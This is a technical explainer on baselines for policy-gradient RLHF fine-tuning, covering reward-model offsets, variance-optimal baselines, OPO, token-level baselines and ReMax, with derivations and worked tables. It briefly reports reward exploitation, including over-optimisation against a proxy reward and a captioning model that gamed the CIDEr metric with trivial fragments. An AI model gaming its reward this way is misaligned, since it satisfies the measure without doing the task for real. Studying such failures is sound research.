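# Baselines for policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models against learned reward models

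## Reward models, policy gradients and the job of a baseline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect human judgements of the model's answers, fit a second network, called the reward model, to those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, laid out the version of this method that later work usually starts from. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for any rule that gives probabilities to actions.

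The last stage runs as a loop. A training program draws a prompt from a dataset, and the policy generates a response, picking each token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to its own probabilities. The reward model scores the prompt and response together with a single number, the reward. The program then shifts the policy's parameters slightly to make this response more or less likely. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a run often goes through thousands or millions of batches.

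Nearly every implementation subtracts a reference value, called the baseline, from the reward before the update. The difference is the advantage, and the update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The idea dates back at least to 1992, when Ronald Williams included an "offset" in his REINFORCE algorithm. A baseline matters more than usual with a learned reward model because the model's raw scores have no natural zero. However, many popular baselines are computed from the policy's own outputs, so they might hide the reward model's mistakes.

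### What preference data leave open

The reward model's training data are comparisons. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs. To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x,y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

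P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

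The learned reward is a fairly noisy proxy for human judgment. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose comparisons they were trained on about 72% of the time, and those of a held-out group about 70% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The loss doesn't change if we add a number c(x), called the prompt offset, to the score of every response to prompt x. The difference inside the loss becomes (r(x, chosen) + c(x)) − (r(x, rejected) + c(x)), and c(x) cancels. This happens for every pair in the dataset because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so c(x) can take a different value for each prompt. For example, one reward model might score answers to cooking questions around 2 and answers to tax questions around −5, while another does the reverse. If the score differences between responses to the same prompt are equal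 in both models, the models have the same loss, and more data of this kind cannot distinguish them.

Developers sometimes train several reward models and look at how far their scores spread. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues with the observation that each model learns its own offsets, so statistics over the raw scores are meaningless. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives theoretical guarantees that such models approximate the true reward, but only up to an additive constant. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, state that once the reward of one reference response is known, a unique reward function fits the data best. Measuring every score relative to a reference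 response is very close to using a baseline.

OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model by a single constant so that answers written by labelers had an average reward of 0. This sets the overall reward level but doesn't change the differences between prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting, for each prompt, the mean reward of the policy's own responses. This removes the prompt-dependent offset c(x) and is in effect a baseline.

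However, a reward model processes the prompt and the response as one text, and Wang and colleagues argue that in practice it often learns an offset tied to both the prompt and the usual format of answers to it. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model gave a tech article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15, ranking the article higher; after their correction, the advertisement ranked first. Such an offset differs between responses to the same prompt, so subtracting one number from all the scores can't correct the ranking error it causes.

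### From rewards to an update

The algebra is shortest if the whole response counts as one action. The InstructGPT paper describes its task this way, as a "bandit" in which the policy receives a prompt, answers it and gets a reward, which ends the episode. Many implementations instead treat every token as a separate action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that this is unnecessary because the reward model scores only finished responses.

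Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and R(x,y) for the reward that goes into the update. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

J = Σ π(y|x) R(x,y),

with the sum running over all possible responses. The gradient ∇ points in the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, part of a course that goes with his book, derives the gradient of J in steps that reduce to these:

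1. Differentiate J. Only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters (taking R as fixed for now), so ∇J = Σ R(x,y) ∇π(y|x). This is correct but useless as it stands. The sum runs over every possible text, and random sampling can't estimate it, because ∇π is not a probability distribution and there is nothing to sample from.
2. Apply the chain rule to the logarithm: ∇log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π ∇log π.
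3. Substitute. Now ∇J = Σ π(y|x) R(x,y) ∇log π(y|x), with the probabilities back in front as weights.

A sum weighted by probabilities is an expectation, so

∇J = E[R S], where S = ∇log π(y|x).

S is the gradient of the sampled response's log-probability, the direction that makes that response more likely. REINFORCE estimates ∇J by sampling a batch of responses, multiplying the S of each by its reward and averaging the results. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, which standard software differentiates automatically.

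### Why a baseline leaves the expected update alone

Replace R by R − b. The expected update changes by −E[b S], so everything turns on the size of that term. If b is the same number whichever response the policy happens to sample, then

E[b S] = b Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b Σ ∇π(y|x) = b ∇[Σ π(y|x)] = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and the policy cannot make every response more likely at once. Adding 5 to every reward pushes each response up in proportion to its probability, and these pushes cancel exactly.

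The baseline can vary from prompt to prompt, depend on the policy's current parameters, or even be random, as long as it is independent of the sampled response given the prompt. For each prompt, E[b S] then factors into E[b] × E[S], and E[S] is zero by the argument above, so E[(R − b) S] = E[R S]. The baseline therefore adds no bias, but it does change the variance of individual updates.

The baseline b needs to be independent of the sampled response. In the extreme case where b is that response's own reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

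Most baselines in use meet the condition. One is the reward of the greedy output, the response produced by taking the most probable token at every step. The sampled response sometimes matches the greedy one, but this is harmless because the greedy output does not depend on what was sampled. The average reward of *other* responses drawn independently for the same prompt also qualifies, as does a prediction of the reward made from the prompt alone. A running average of past rewards qualifies if the current reward is added to it only after the update.

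The mean reward over a group of k samples is not a valid baseline if it includes the response being judged, but the error is mild. Lambert's formulas imply that the reward minus the group mean equals (k−1)/k times the difference between the reward and the average of the other k−1 rewards. With four samples, the expected update points in the right direction but is three quarters of its proper size, which a larger step size corrects.

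The program must also treat b as a constant when it differentiates, which is easy to get wrong in code. b often depends on the policy's parameters. A value model (a network that predicts the expected reward) may share layers with the policy, and a reward that includes the KL penalty, explained below, contains the policy's log-probabilities. The software minimises the loss −(R − b) log π(y|x). If it also differentiates b, the update gains an extra term, −log π(y|x) ∇b. The average of this term is ∇b multiplied by the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its responses are, which can be large for long responses. Training would then also push the baseline up. The code in Lambert's book avoids this by detaching the advantages from the gradient computation before using them in the policy's loss.

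The baseline is part of the gradient estimator, not the objective. If b is exactly the policy's expected reward, the expected advantage is zero for every policy, so maximising it could not train a model.

### One prompt, three responses

In this example, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the policy has one adjustable number per response. A softmax, as in the last layer of a language model, converts these numbers into probabilities, so a higher number means a higher probability. S is then a list with 1 in the position of the sampled response and 0 elsewhere, minus the list of current probabilities. The baseline in the table is 9, the reward of A, the most probable response.

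| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward R | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| S if sampled | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) |
| Update without baseline, R S | (4.5, −2.7, −1.8) | (−6.5, 9.1, −2.6) | (−4.0, −2.4, 6.4) |
| Advantage, R − 9 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Update with baseline, (R − 9) S | (0, 0, 0) | (−2.0, 2.8, −0.8) | (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) |

The expected update is the average of the three updates, weighted by the probability of each response. For A's number, the expected change is 0.5 × 4.5 − 0.3 × 6.5 − 0.2 × 4.0 = −0.5 without a baseline and 0 − 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.5 with one. The other two positions also match, so the expected update is (−0.5, 0.9, −0.4) in both cases. B's number rises on average because B's reward is above the policy's average of 10, while A's and C's numbers fall because their rewards are below it.

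Individual updates are very different with and without the baseline. Without it, every update raises the probability of the sampled response, even if that response is C, the worst of the three, because all the rewards are positive. Only the average over many draws corrects this. With the baseline, drawing C immediately lowers its probability.

Suppose training had left the reward model with an offset of 100 on this prompt, which would never show up in the preference data. The expected update would still be (−0.5, 0.9, −0.4), but without a baseline, a single draw of C would push C's number up by 108 × 0.8 = 86.4 instead of 6.4. The greedy baseline would also rise by 100, to 109, and the last two rows of the table would not change.

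### The KL penalty

In most RLHF runs R is not simply the reward model's score. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model and charge the policy for moving away from it:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has doubled the probability of a response, the logarithm is about 0.69 and the penalty is 0.69β. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the penalty its name. OpenAI added the penalty to InstructGPT's training to limit over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial, because without it the model's text loses coherence. Lambert notes that developers often weaken or drop it when the reward comes from a checkable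 answer, as in mathematics, where there is less to exploit.

Implementations differ in where they apply the KL penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the usual form for PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, which includes the penalty in the reward. Each token's reward then contains that token's share of the penalty, and only the last token's reward also contains the reward model's score. GRPO, a later algorithm popular for training on reasoning tasks, normally leaves the reward unchanged and adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term. This choice determines whether the rewards used to compute the baseline b include the penalty.

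With the penalty inside R, R depends on the policy's parameters, so the derivation above gains a term from differentiating the logarithm. That term is −β E[S], which is zero by the same identity that keeps baselines from biasing the gradient, so ∇J = E[R S] still holds.

The penalised objective also has a known optimal solution, given by Zeng and colleagues, in which each response has a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies all of these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. So a prompt offset affects neither the reward model's loss nor the optimal policy. It can still dominate individual updates during training, and a large part of a baseline's job is to remove it from them.

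### The candidates

The options in use differ in where the reference value comes from:

- The greedy baseline is the reward of the greedy output for the same prompt.
- The leave-one-out baseline, for one of k sampled outputs, is the average reward of the other k−1.
- The group mean is the average reward of all k sampled outputs, including the one under judgement.
- A running average is the mean of the rewards from earlier training steps, usually one number for all prompts.
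- A value model is a second trained network that predicts the expected reward, and PPO uses one.
- A fixed reference baseline is the reward of responses that do not change during training, such as those that *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) collects offline.

A baseline is *self-referential* if it is computed from the current policy's own outputs, scored by the same reward model that scores the response being judged. The greedy baseline, the leave-one-out baseline and the group mean are all self-referential. A fixed reference baseline is not, because its responses stay the same as the policy changes, even though the same reward model scores them. Running averages and value models are less directly self-referential, since they summarize the scores that the reward model gave to outputs from earlier versions of the policy.

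Any baseline that scores responses to the same prompt, including the fixed reference baseline, cancels the prompt offset c(x) completely. A value model cancels as much of the offset as it has learned to predict, and a single running average leaves the differences between prompts in place. However, an error that the reward model makes equally on the sampled response and on the baseline's responses also drops out of the advantage.

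## How a baseline changes the variance of the gradient

Any baseline that ignores the sampled response leaves the expected update where it was. Apart from compute, the reason to prefer one such baseline to another is how far single updates scatter around that expectation. An update has one entry for each of the model's parameters, and the usual measure of scatter adds up the variances of all the entries. For one prompt and one sampled response this comes to

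V(b) = E[‖(R − b)S − ∇J‖²] = E[(R − b)² ‖S‖²] − ‖∇J‖².

Here ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the log-probability gradient. It measures how strongly a response moves the parameters for a given advantage. The last term doesn't contain b, so the baseline affects only E[(R − b)² ‖S‖²]. Averaging over n independent responses divides V by n, so halving V reduces the variance of the average as much as doubling the batch does.

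### The best value and the cost of missing it

The variance-minimising baseline follows from V(b) in three steps:

1. Multiply out the square. The part that involves b is b² E[‖S‖²] − 2b E[R‖S‖²], a parabola that opens upwards.
2. Set the derivative to zero. The lowest point is at b* = E[R‖S‖²] / E[‖S‖²].
3. Complete the square. The variance at any other value is V(b) = V(b*) + (b − b*)² E[‖S‖²].

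So b* is a weighted average of the rewards, with each response weighted by its probability times ‖S‖². A response with a large ‖S‖² produces a large update unless its advantage is small, and the best baseline is therefore closer to the rewards of such responses.

The excess variance grows with the square of the distance between the baseline b and its optimal value b*, so a baseline that is too high adds as much variance as one that is too low by the same amount. Using no baseline is the same as setting b = 0, which adds b*² E[‖S‖²]. If b* is positive, a baseline reduces variance compared with using none only when it lies between 0 and 2b*. Outside that range, it makes the updates noisier.

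Many baselines are random themselves, for example because they average the rewards of a few other sampled outputs. If b is independent of the sampled response given the prompt, the formula still holds with (b − b*)² replaced by its expectation,

E[(b − b*)²] = (E[b] − b*)² + Var(b).

Adding samples to an average of this kind reduces the sampling noise, Var(b), but does not change the squared offset, (E[b] − b*)².

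### Two responses, one parameter

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 2 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of giving the better one. The better response has probability 0.3. Then S is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if the policy samples the better response and −0.3 if it samples the worse one, so E[‖S‖²] = 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The true gradient also happens to be 0.21. The greedy output is the worse response, because it is more probable, and its reward is 1.

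| Baseline | b | Update if the better response is drawn | Update if the worse response is drawn | Variance | Variance with 10 added to both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.40 | −0.30 | 0.607 | 28.7 |
| Greedy reward | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Expected reward | 1.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| b* | 1.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

The average update is 0.21 in all four rows. Without a baseline, seven draws out of ten push the policy towards the worse response, and the rarer, larger update from the better response offsets them. With b* = 1.7, both draws give the same update, so the variance is zero. Each entry in the variance column equals (b − 1.7)² × 0.21. Adding an offset of 10 to the prompt's rewards raises b* to 11.7, and the variance without a baseline becomes 11.7² × 0.21 ≈ 28.7. The baselines in the other three rows also rise by 10, so the variance in those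 rows doesn't change.

When the baseline is random, the excess variance depends on both how far its mean is from b* and how much it varies. If b is the reward of one other sampled response, its mean is 1.3 and its variance is 0.21, so the excess is (0.4² + 0.21) × 0.21 ≈ 0.078, which is still lower than with the greedy reward. Averaging the rewards of four other responses cuts the variance of b to a quarter and the excess to about 0.045. With more samples, the excess approaches 0.034 rather than zero, because the expected reward still differs from b* by 0.4.

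Zero variance is specific to the case of one parameter and two responses. In the earlier example with three responses (probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 9, 13 and 8), b* is about 10.19 and the expected reward is 10. The variance is 66.3 without a baseline, 2.72 with the greedy reward, 1.86 with the expected reward and 1.84 with b*. Any of the three baselines removes most of the variance, and switching from the expected reward to b* barely reduces it further.

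### When the expected reward is the best choice

The distance between b* and the expected reward is

b* − E[R] = Cov(R, ‖S‖²) / E[‖S‖²],

where Cov is the covariance. The two coincide only if the reward is uncorrelated with ‖S‖². In the two-response example the covariance is positive, because the better response is also the rarer one and rarer responses have larger gradients. At a probability of 0.5 both responses have the same ‖S‖², and the expected reward is optimal. Once the better response has probability 0.9, the expected reward is 1.9 but b* has dropped to 1.1, since the worse response is now the rare one.

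Researchers worked this out for general reinforcement learning long before RLHF. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013, dating from 2001) traces the use of the average reward as a baseline to a 1984 proposal by Richard Sutton, who argued for it on intuition. Williams, who proved that baselines add no bias, still found "no basis for choosing" among them in 1992. Peter Dayan had already solved the two-action case in 1990. His optimal baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action, which in the example gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7.

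Weaver and Tao nevertheless state in their abstract that the optimal constant baseline equals the long-term average reward. Their theorem concerns a different kind of task, which runs indefinitely and in which every action can affect all later rewards. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much those later rewards count. As it approaches 1, most of the rewards credited to an action arrive long after its influence has faded. Those rewards have almost no correlation with the gradient of that action, so the best baseline approaches the average reward. Weaver and Tao tested constant baselines between 0 and 1.4 times the average reward in a three-state system, generating 300 gradient estimates for each. The best constant was about 0.6 times the average at a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average at 0.99.

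This limit doesn't apply to RLHF, where a single score depends on the whole response, so there is no long series of unrelated later rewards to shrink the correlation toward zero. For tasks with an immediate reward, Weaver and Tao's optimality condition reduces to the formula for b* above.

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived b* and the excess-variance formula for baselines that depend on what the policy observes. If the observation is the prompt, the total excess is the average over prompts of (b − b*)² E[‖S‖²], so the same error in b adds more variance on prompts where the responses have large gradients. They say that the widely used expected value may, perhaps surprisingly, not be the best baseline, but that it works well if ‖S‖² and the value are nearly independent. In a three-state problem where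 they could compute every quantity exactly, the expected value gave better gradient estimates than no baseline, and the optimal baseline gave the best estimates.

Papers on language models differ on whether the average reward is the baseline that minimises variance. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, note that the average reward is not optimal but that practitioners use it widely. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) derives the optimal baseline, b*, and states the condition under which the average reward equals it. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, state without this condition that the expected reward for a prompt is the baseline that minimises variance.

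This is wrong as a general statement. Xu and Ding's method assumes rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the two responses in the example had those rewards, the expected reward would be 0.3 and b* would be 0.7. Subtracting a constant 1 from every reward would then give a smaller excess variance than subtracting the expected reward (0.019 against 0.034). The expected reward minimises E[(R − b)²], the average squared advantage. The variance of the gradient weights each squared advantage by ‖S‖², so the two criteria give the same baseline only if these weights are unrelated to the reward. The mistake doesn't bias their updates, though, and the expected reward can still be close to b*, as the three-response example shows.

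The same problem arises when a baseline varies from token to token. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) list two assumptions under which the expected reward given the text so far would be the optimal baseline. The gradients of different tokens must be uncorrelated, and the size of a token's gradient must depend only on the preceding text, not on which token the policy picks. The second is hard to believe for a language model, since an unlikely token produces a much larger gradient than a likely one.

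### Approximating b*

Computing b* requires ‖S‖² for every response. Ordinary training code doesn't compute these values, because it sums the gradients of many responses in one backward pass. Three recent methods get around this in different ways, but all were tested on mathematics problems, with a rule that checks the final answer instead of a learned reward model. With rewards of 1 and 0, b* is the share of correct answers, weighted by ‖S‖². A learned reward model gives graded scores, and these experiments don't show how strongly such scores correlate with ‖S‖².

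**Weighting by length.** Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, assume that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal (at right angles to each other) and that their lengths all follow the same distribution. The squared length of a sum of orthogonal vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, so ‖S‖² is then proportional to the number of tokens l in the response. The baseline becomes a length-weighted average over the k sampled outputs,

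b = Σ lᵢRᵢ / Σ lᵢ.

For a correct answer of 900 tokens and a wrong one of 100, OPO's length-weighted baseline is 0.9, while the group mean would be 0.5. OPO needs almost no computation beyond generating the group of samples.

The length-weighted average includes the response being scored, so that response's advantage equals (1 − lᵢ/Σl) times the difference between its reward and the length-weighted average of the others. In a group with lengths of 100, 100, 100 and 700 tokens, the advantage is 90% of that difference for each short response and 30% for the long one. The plain group mean scales every advantage by the same factor, which a larger step size can offset. With the length-weighted average, the factor depends on the response's length, so the expected update is no longer exactly proportional to the gradient. Leaving the response being scored out of both sums in the average would avoid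 this.

To test the baseline, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on long worked solutions, then trained it with either OPO or GRPO, using eight responses per question and no KL penalty. They averaged the results over the last five checkpoints. Accuracy on single attempts barely differed. OPO scored 95.26% on MATH-500 and GRPO scored 95.10%. On the AIME, an American school competition, OPO scored 68.50% and GRPO 67.96% on the 2024 problems, and 50.00% and 50.21% on the 2025 problems. The largest gap was in the share of 2025 AIME problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts, which was 85.33% for OPO and 81.33% for GRPO, a difference of about one problem out of thirty. Even these small differences can't be attributed to the baseline alone, because GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and OPO doesn't.

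**Weighting token by token.** Li and colleagues argue that a single number per response is too coarse for long answers. They write the update as a sum over tokens, Σ (R − Bₜ)sₜ, where sₜ is the gradient of the log-probability of the token at position t and Bₜ is a baseline for that position. (This is the case of one reward at the end of the response.) The exact optimum for Bₜ depends on how sₜ lines up with the gradient of every other token, and to compute it a program would have to store, for every token, a vector as long as the model's list of parameters. Li and colleagues reach a usable formula through three approximations:

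- They assume that the gradients of tokens in one response point in broadly similar directions, which lets them replace the alignment terms by a sum of squared gradient lengths.
- They assume that the squared lengths still to come after position t add up to about the same total for all responses to a prompt. This gives a blend of a weighted average and the plain mean, of which they keep only the weighted average.
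- They replace the squared length of each token's gradient by wₜ = 1 − 2π(yₜ) + Σ π(v)², where π(yₜ) is the probability of the sampled token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Computing wₜ takes no extra backward pass, because the program already has all the probabilities it uses. If one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, sampling the likely one gives wₜ ≈ 0.0002 and sampling the unlikely one gives about 1.96. wₜ is exactly the squared gradient with respect to the model's final scores for each token. Li and colleagues show that it is nearly proportional to the squared gradient of the last layer and assume that this proportionality extends to the rest of the network. Bₜ is the average reward of the responses that have reached position t, with each response weighted by the sum of its w values up to that position.

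This reasoning conflicts with OPO's, which treats the token gradients as orthogonal. Li and colleagues support their assumption by reporting that a version weighted only by the current token's w, ignoring earlier tokens, did consistently worse. They also found that responses of equal length differed widely in total w, and that longer responses could have a lower total than shorter ones in the same group. These findings are evidence against using length as a stand-in for ‖S‖², although total w is itself only a stand-in.

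The experiments covered ordinary answers and answers for which the model could write and run Python code. For the ordinary answers, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on 16 responses per problem with no KL penalty. The table shows each method's best accuracy during training, in per cent.

| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
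| Group mean (GRPO) | 25.31 | 31.35 | 80.86 | 90.50 |
| Leave-one-out | 24.38 | 28.96 | 74.53 | 90.56 |
| Length-weighted (OPO) | 27.29 | 35.31 | 84.53 | 93.31 |
| One b* per response, weighted by total w | 30.10 | 33.13 | 80.55 | 90.75 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.31 | 37.29 | 85.08 | 93.43 |

The Optimal Token Baseline came first on all four tests and again in the runs with code. The other results fit the theory less well. The length-weighted baseline beat the supposedly better approximation of b* on three of the four tests, and that approximation did about as well as the group mean on two of them.

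Much of the gap probably comes from how long each run stayed stable. Li and colleagues describe a collapse in which the size of the gradient surges and accuracy falls. All the competing methods eventually collapsed, and in the runs with code most did so within about 100 steps. Training with the Optimal Token Baseline stayed stable, and groups of 4 responses did about as well as groups of 32, which cut the number of generated tokens by roughly two thirds. These runs had no KL penalty, so a typical RLHF run might have less instability for a better baseline to reduce.

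**Computing the gradient norms.** The third method, from Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computes the actual ‖S‖² over the full model with one additional backward pass per response. The baseline for each response is the ‖S‖²-weighted average reward of the other responses in its group. The independence condition holds because the response's own reward is excluded. Huang et al. include the KL penalty in the rewards and prove that b* must then average the penalised rewards. The full method, OBLR-PO, also uses a learning rate that increases with the estimated reliability of the gradient.

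Weights of this kind are useful only when the group is reasonably large. With one other response in the group, the weighted and unweighted averages are equal, and in the two-response example both leave an excess variance of 0.078. With seven others, the unweighted average leaves 0.040 and the weighted average leaves 0.013.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on groups of eight responses for up to 285 steps. At a fixed learning rate, their baseline had higher final accuracy than PPO, GRPO, the leave-one-out baseline and the greedy baseline on all four tests. The margins over the runner-up were small: 55.0% against 52.5% on AMC 2023 (one problem out of forty), 85.9% against 85.6% on GSM8K, 71.8% against 70.8% on MATH-500 and 25.7% against 24.6% on OlympiadBench. The adaptive learning rate raised the first three scores and lowered the OlympiadBench score.

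They also measured the noise in the gradient, as its variance divided by its squared size. In units of 10,000, this ratio was 1.34 for their baseline, 1.43 for GRPO, 1.63 for the greedy baseline, 1.67 for leave-one-out and 1.74 for PPO. Their ratio is about 20% lower than leave-one-out's, roughly the reduction that 25% more independent samples would bring. The additional backward pass raised the time per training step from about 39 seconds to 67.

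## Using the reward of the greedy output

One extra response per prompt is enough to give each prompt its own baseline. If the policy generates that response greedily, the baseline has no sampling noise, so Var(b) in the excess-variance formula is zero. The only remaining term is the squared distance between the greedy reward and b*, which can be small or large.

### The procedure

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, built an RLHF algorithm on this baseline. For each batch of prompts, the program goes through six steps:

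1. It samples a response y to each prompt x from the policy.
2. It generates a second response g to the same prompt with sampling switched off, so that the policy always takes its most probable token.
3. It scores both with the reward model and computes the advantage, r(x,y) − r(x,g).
4. It runs the sampled response through the policy again to get the log-probability of each token.
5. It adds up these log-probabilities, multiplies the sum by the advantage, flips the sign and averages over the batch. The result is the loss.
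6. It changes the policy's parameters to lower the loss.

The program uses only the greedy response's reward, in step 3, and never trains on the response itself. Training on it as if it were another sample would bias the gradient, because REINFORCE requires each response to appear as often as its probability under the model, and the greedy output would be included every time.

ReMax subtracts the greedy output's score only from the reward model's score, so the KL penalty has no baseline. Li and colleagues describe two ways to apply the penalty. The one-step form penalises each token by its own log-ratio between the policy and the starting model. The full-step form, which PPO uses, also adds the log-ratios of all later tokens. Only the full-step form gives the exact gradient of the penalised reward, because an early token affects later penalties. Li and colleagues found that both forms work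 in practice. The one-step form is less noisy, while the full-step form penalises drift more strongly.

Generating the greedy response lengthens each training step. In one experiment with Llama-2-7B on four GPUs, generating both responses took 9.2 seconds per step, and the backward pass took 4.0 seconds. If the two responses took equally long, the greedy one accounted for about a third of the combined 13.2 seconds.

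### From image captions to chat models

The method became known through image captioning. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, trained networks to raise CIDEr, an automatic metric that compares a caption with captions people wrote for the same image. They computed the advantage as the CIDEr score of a sampled caption minus that of the greedy caption. They started from a network already trained to imitate human captions. The new training raised their simplest model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3.

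They chose the greedy caption because it needs only one additional forward pass and no second network to train, and because the finished system would also produce captions by greedy decoding. They argued that comparing samples with the test-time output forces the model to improve at test-time decoding.

The last reason is weaker than it sounds. A valid baseline doesn't change the expected update, so training still maximises the average reward of *sampled* captions. The paper's results also suggest that the agreement between training and testing comes from reinforcement learning in general. Before reinforcement learning, replacing greedy decoding with beam search (which keeps several candidate captions at each step) improved one of the attention models from 97.9 to 99.4. Afterwards, beam search added only 0.3 points with the greedy baseline, 0.1 with a learned baseline and 0.3 with no baseline.

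For the same type of model, the average CIDEr over four runs was 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline, so most of the gain came from having any baseline. Rennie and colleagues also tried giving each word its own baseline by keeping the sampled words before it and completing the caption greedily. The gradient estimate is still unbiased, because the baseline for a word doesn't depend on that word, but this brought no significant gain.

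*BanditSum* (2018) extended the greedy baseline to extractive summarisation, where a model selects sentences from a document. The paper describes it as intuitively satisfying that a sampled selection becomes more likely only if its summary earns a higher reward than the greedy one. A baseline with this property can still be far from b*.

ReMax replaced the fixed metric with a learned reward model. Li and colleagues chose the greedy reward because it adapts to the prompt and the current policy and is easy to compute. They considered the expected reward and b* intractable in practice. However, the average reward of other sampled outputs adapts in the same way and is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward. The greedy output's advantage over such an average is that it involves no randomness.

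They also describe the greedy reward as the mode of the reward distribution, which isn't true in general. Suppose a policy starts its answer with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes" it chooses evenly between two continuations, and after "No" it has only one. The greedy output is one of the "Yes" answers, which each have probability 0.3, while the "No" answer has probability 0.4. For long responses, the greedy output may be very unlikely and its reward unrepresentative of the policy's responses.

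A learned reward model also usually has no reference answer, whereas CIDEr compares both the sampled and the greedy caption with human captions of the same image. Even so, CIDEr could still be exploited. When Rennie and colleagues left the end-of-sentence marker out of the CIDEr calculation, most of the gains came from trivial fragments such as "with a". The greedy baseline did not prevent this, and they fixed it by counting the marker as a word.

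### Why the estimate stays unbiased

The reward of the greedy output is a valid baseline even though it depends on the policy's parameters, because a baseline only has to be independent of the *sampled response*. The prompt and the current parameters determine the greedy output, whatever the policy samples. Rennie and colleagues point out that a baseline may be a function of the parameters, and the proof in *ReMax* relies on the baseline's independence from the sampled response.

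The derivative of the greedy reward isn't a problem either. A small change in the parameters usually doesn't change which token is most probable at each step, so the greedy output and its score stay the same. The score jumps at the rare points where a token changes, and software can't differentiate through the choice of a token anyway. But if the baseline included the greedy output's KL penalty, which changes smoothly with the parameters, the program would have to treat that penalty as a constant.

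Dividing by length can make the baseline bias the gradient. Li and colleagues mention that ReMax can normalise the log-likelihood across tokens to stabilise training. If the program divides each response's log-probability by that response's own length l, the baseline contributes b E[S/l] = b ∇E[1/l], which is zero only if the average of 1/l doesn't depend on the parameters. The update then lowers the log-probability of each token less in a long response with a negative advantage than in a short one with the same advantage, so a baseline that is too high favours long responses. Summing the token log-probabilities, as in step 5, avoids this.

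### When the greedy reward is far from the average

If the greedy output scores much better than most samples, nearly all advantages are negative. Most updates then make the sampled response less likely and spread the lost probability over all the other responses, good and bad. Only the occasional sample that scores higher than the greedy output is reinforced. If the greedy reward is far below the average, almost every sampled response is made more likely instead. The expected update is correct in both cases, but estimating it accurately takes many samples.

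Rennie and colleagues found that the greedy baseline gave a lower gradient variance than the learned baseline over most of training. During the first epoch, however, its variance was much higher, because most sampled captions scored significantly lower than the greedy caption.

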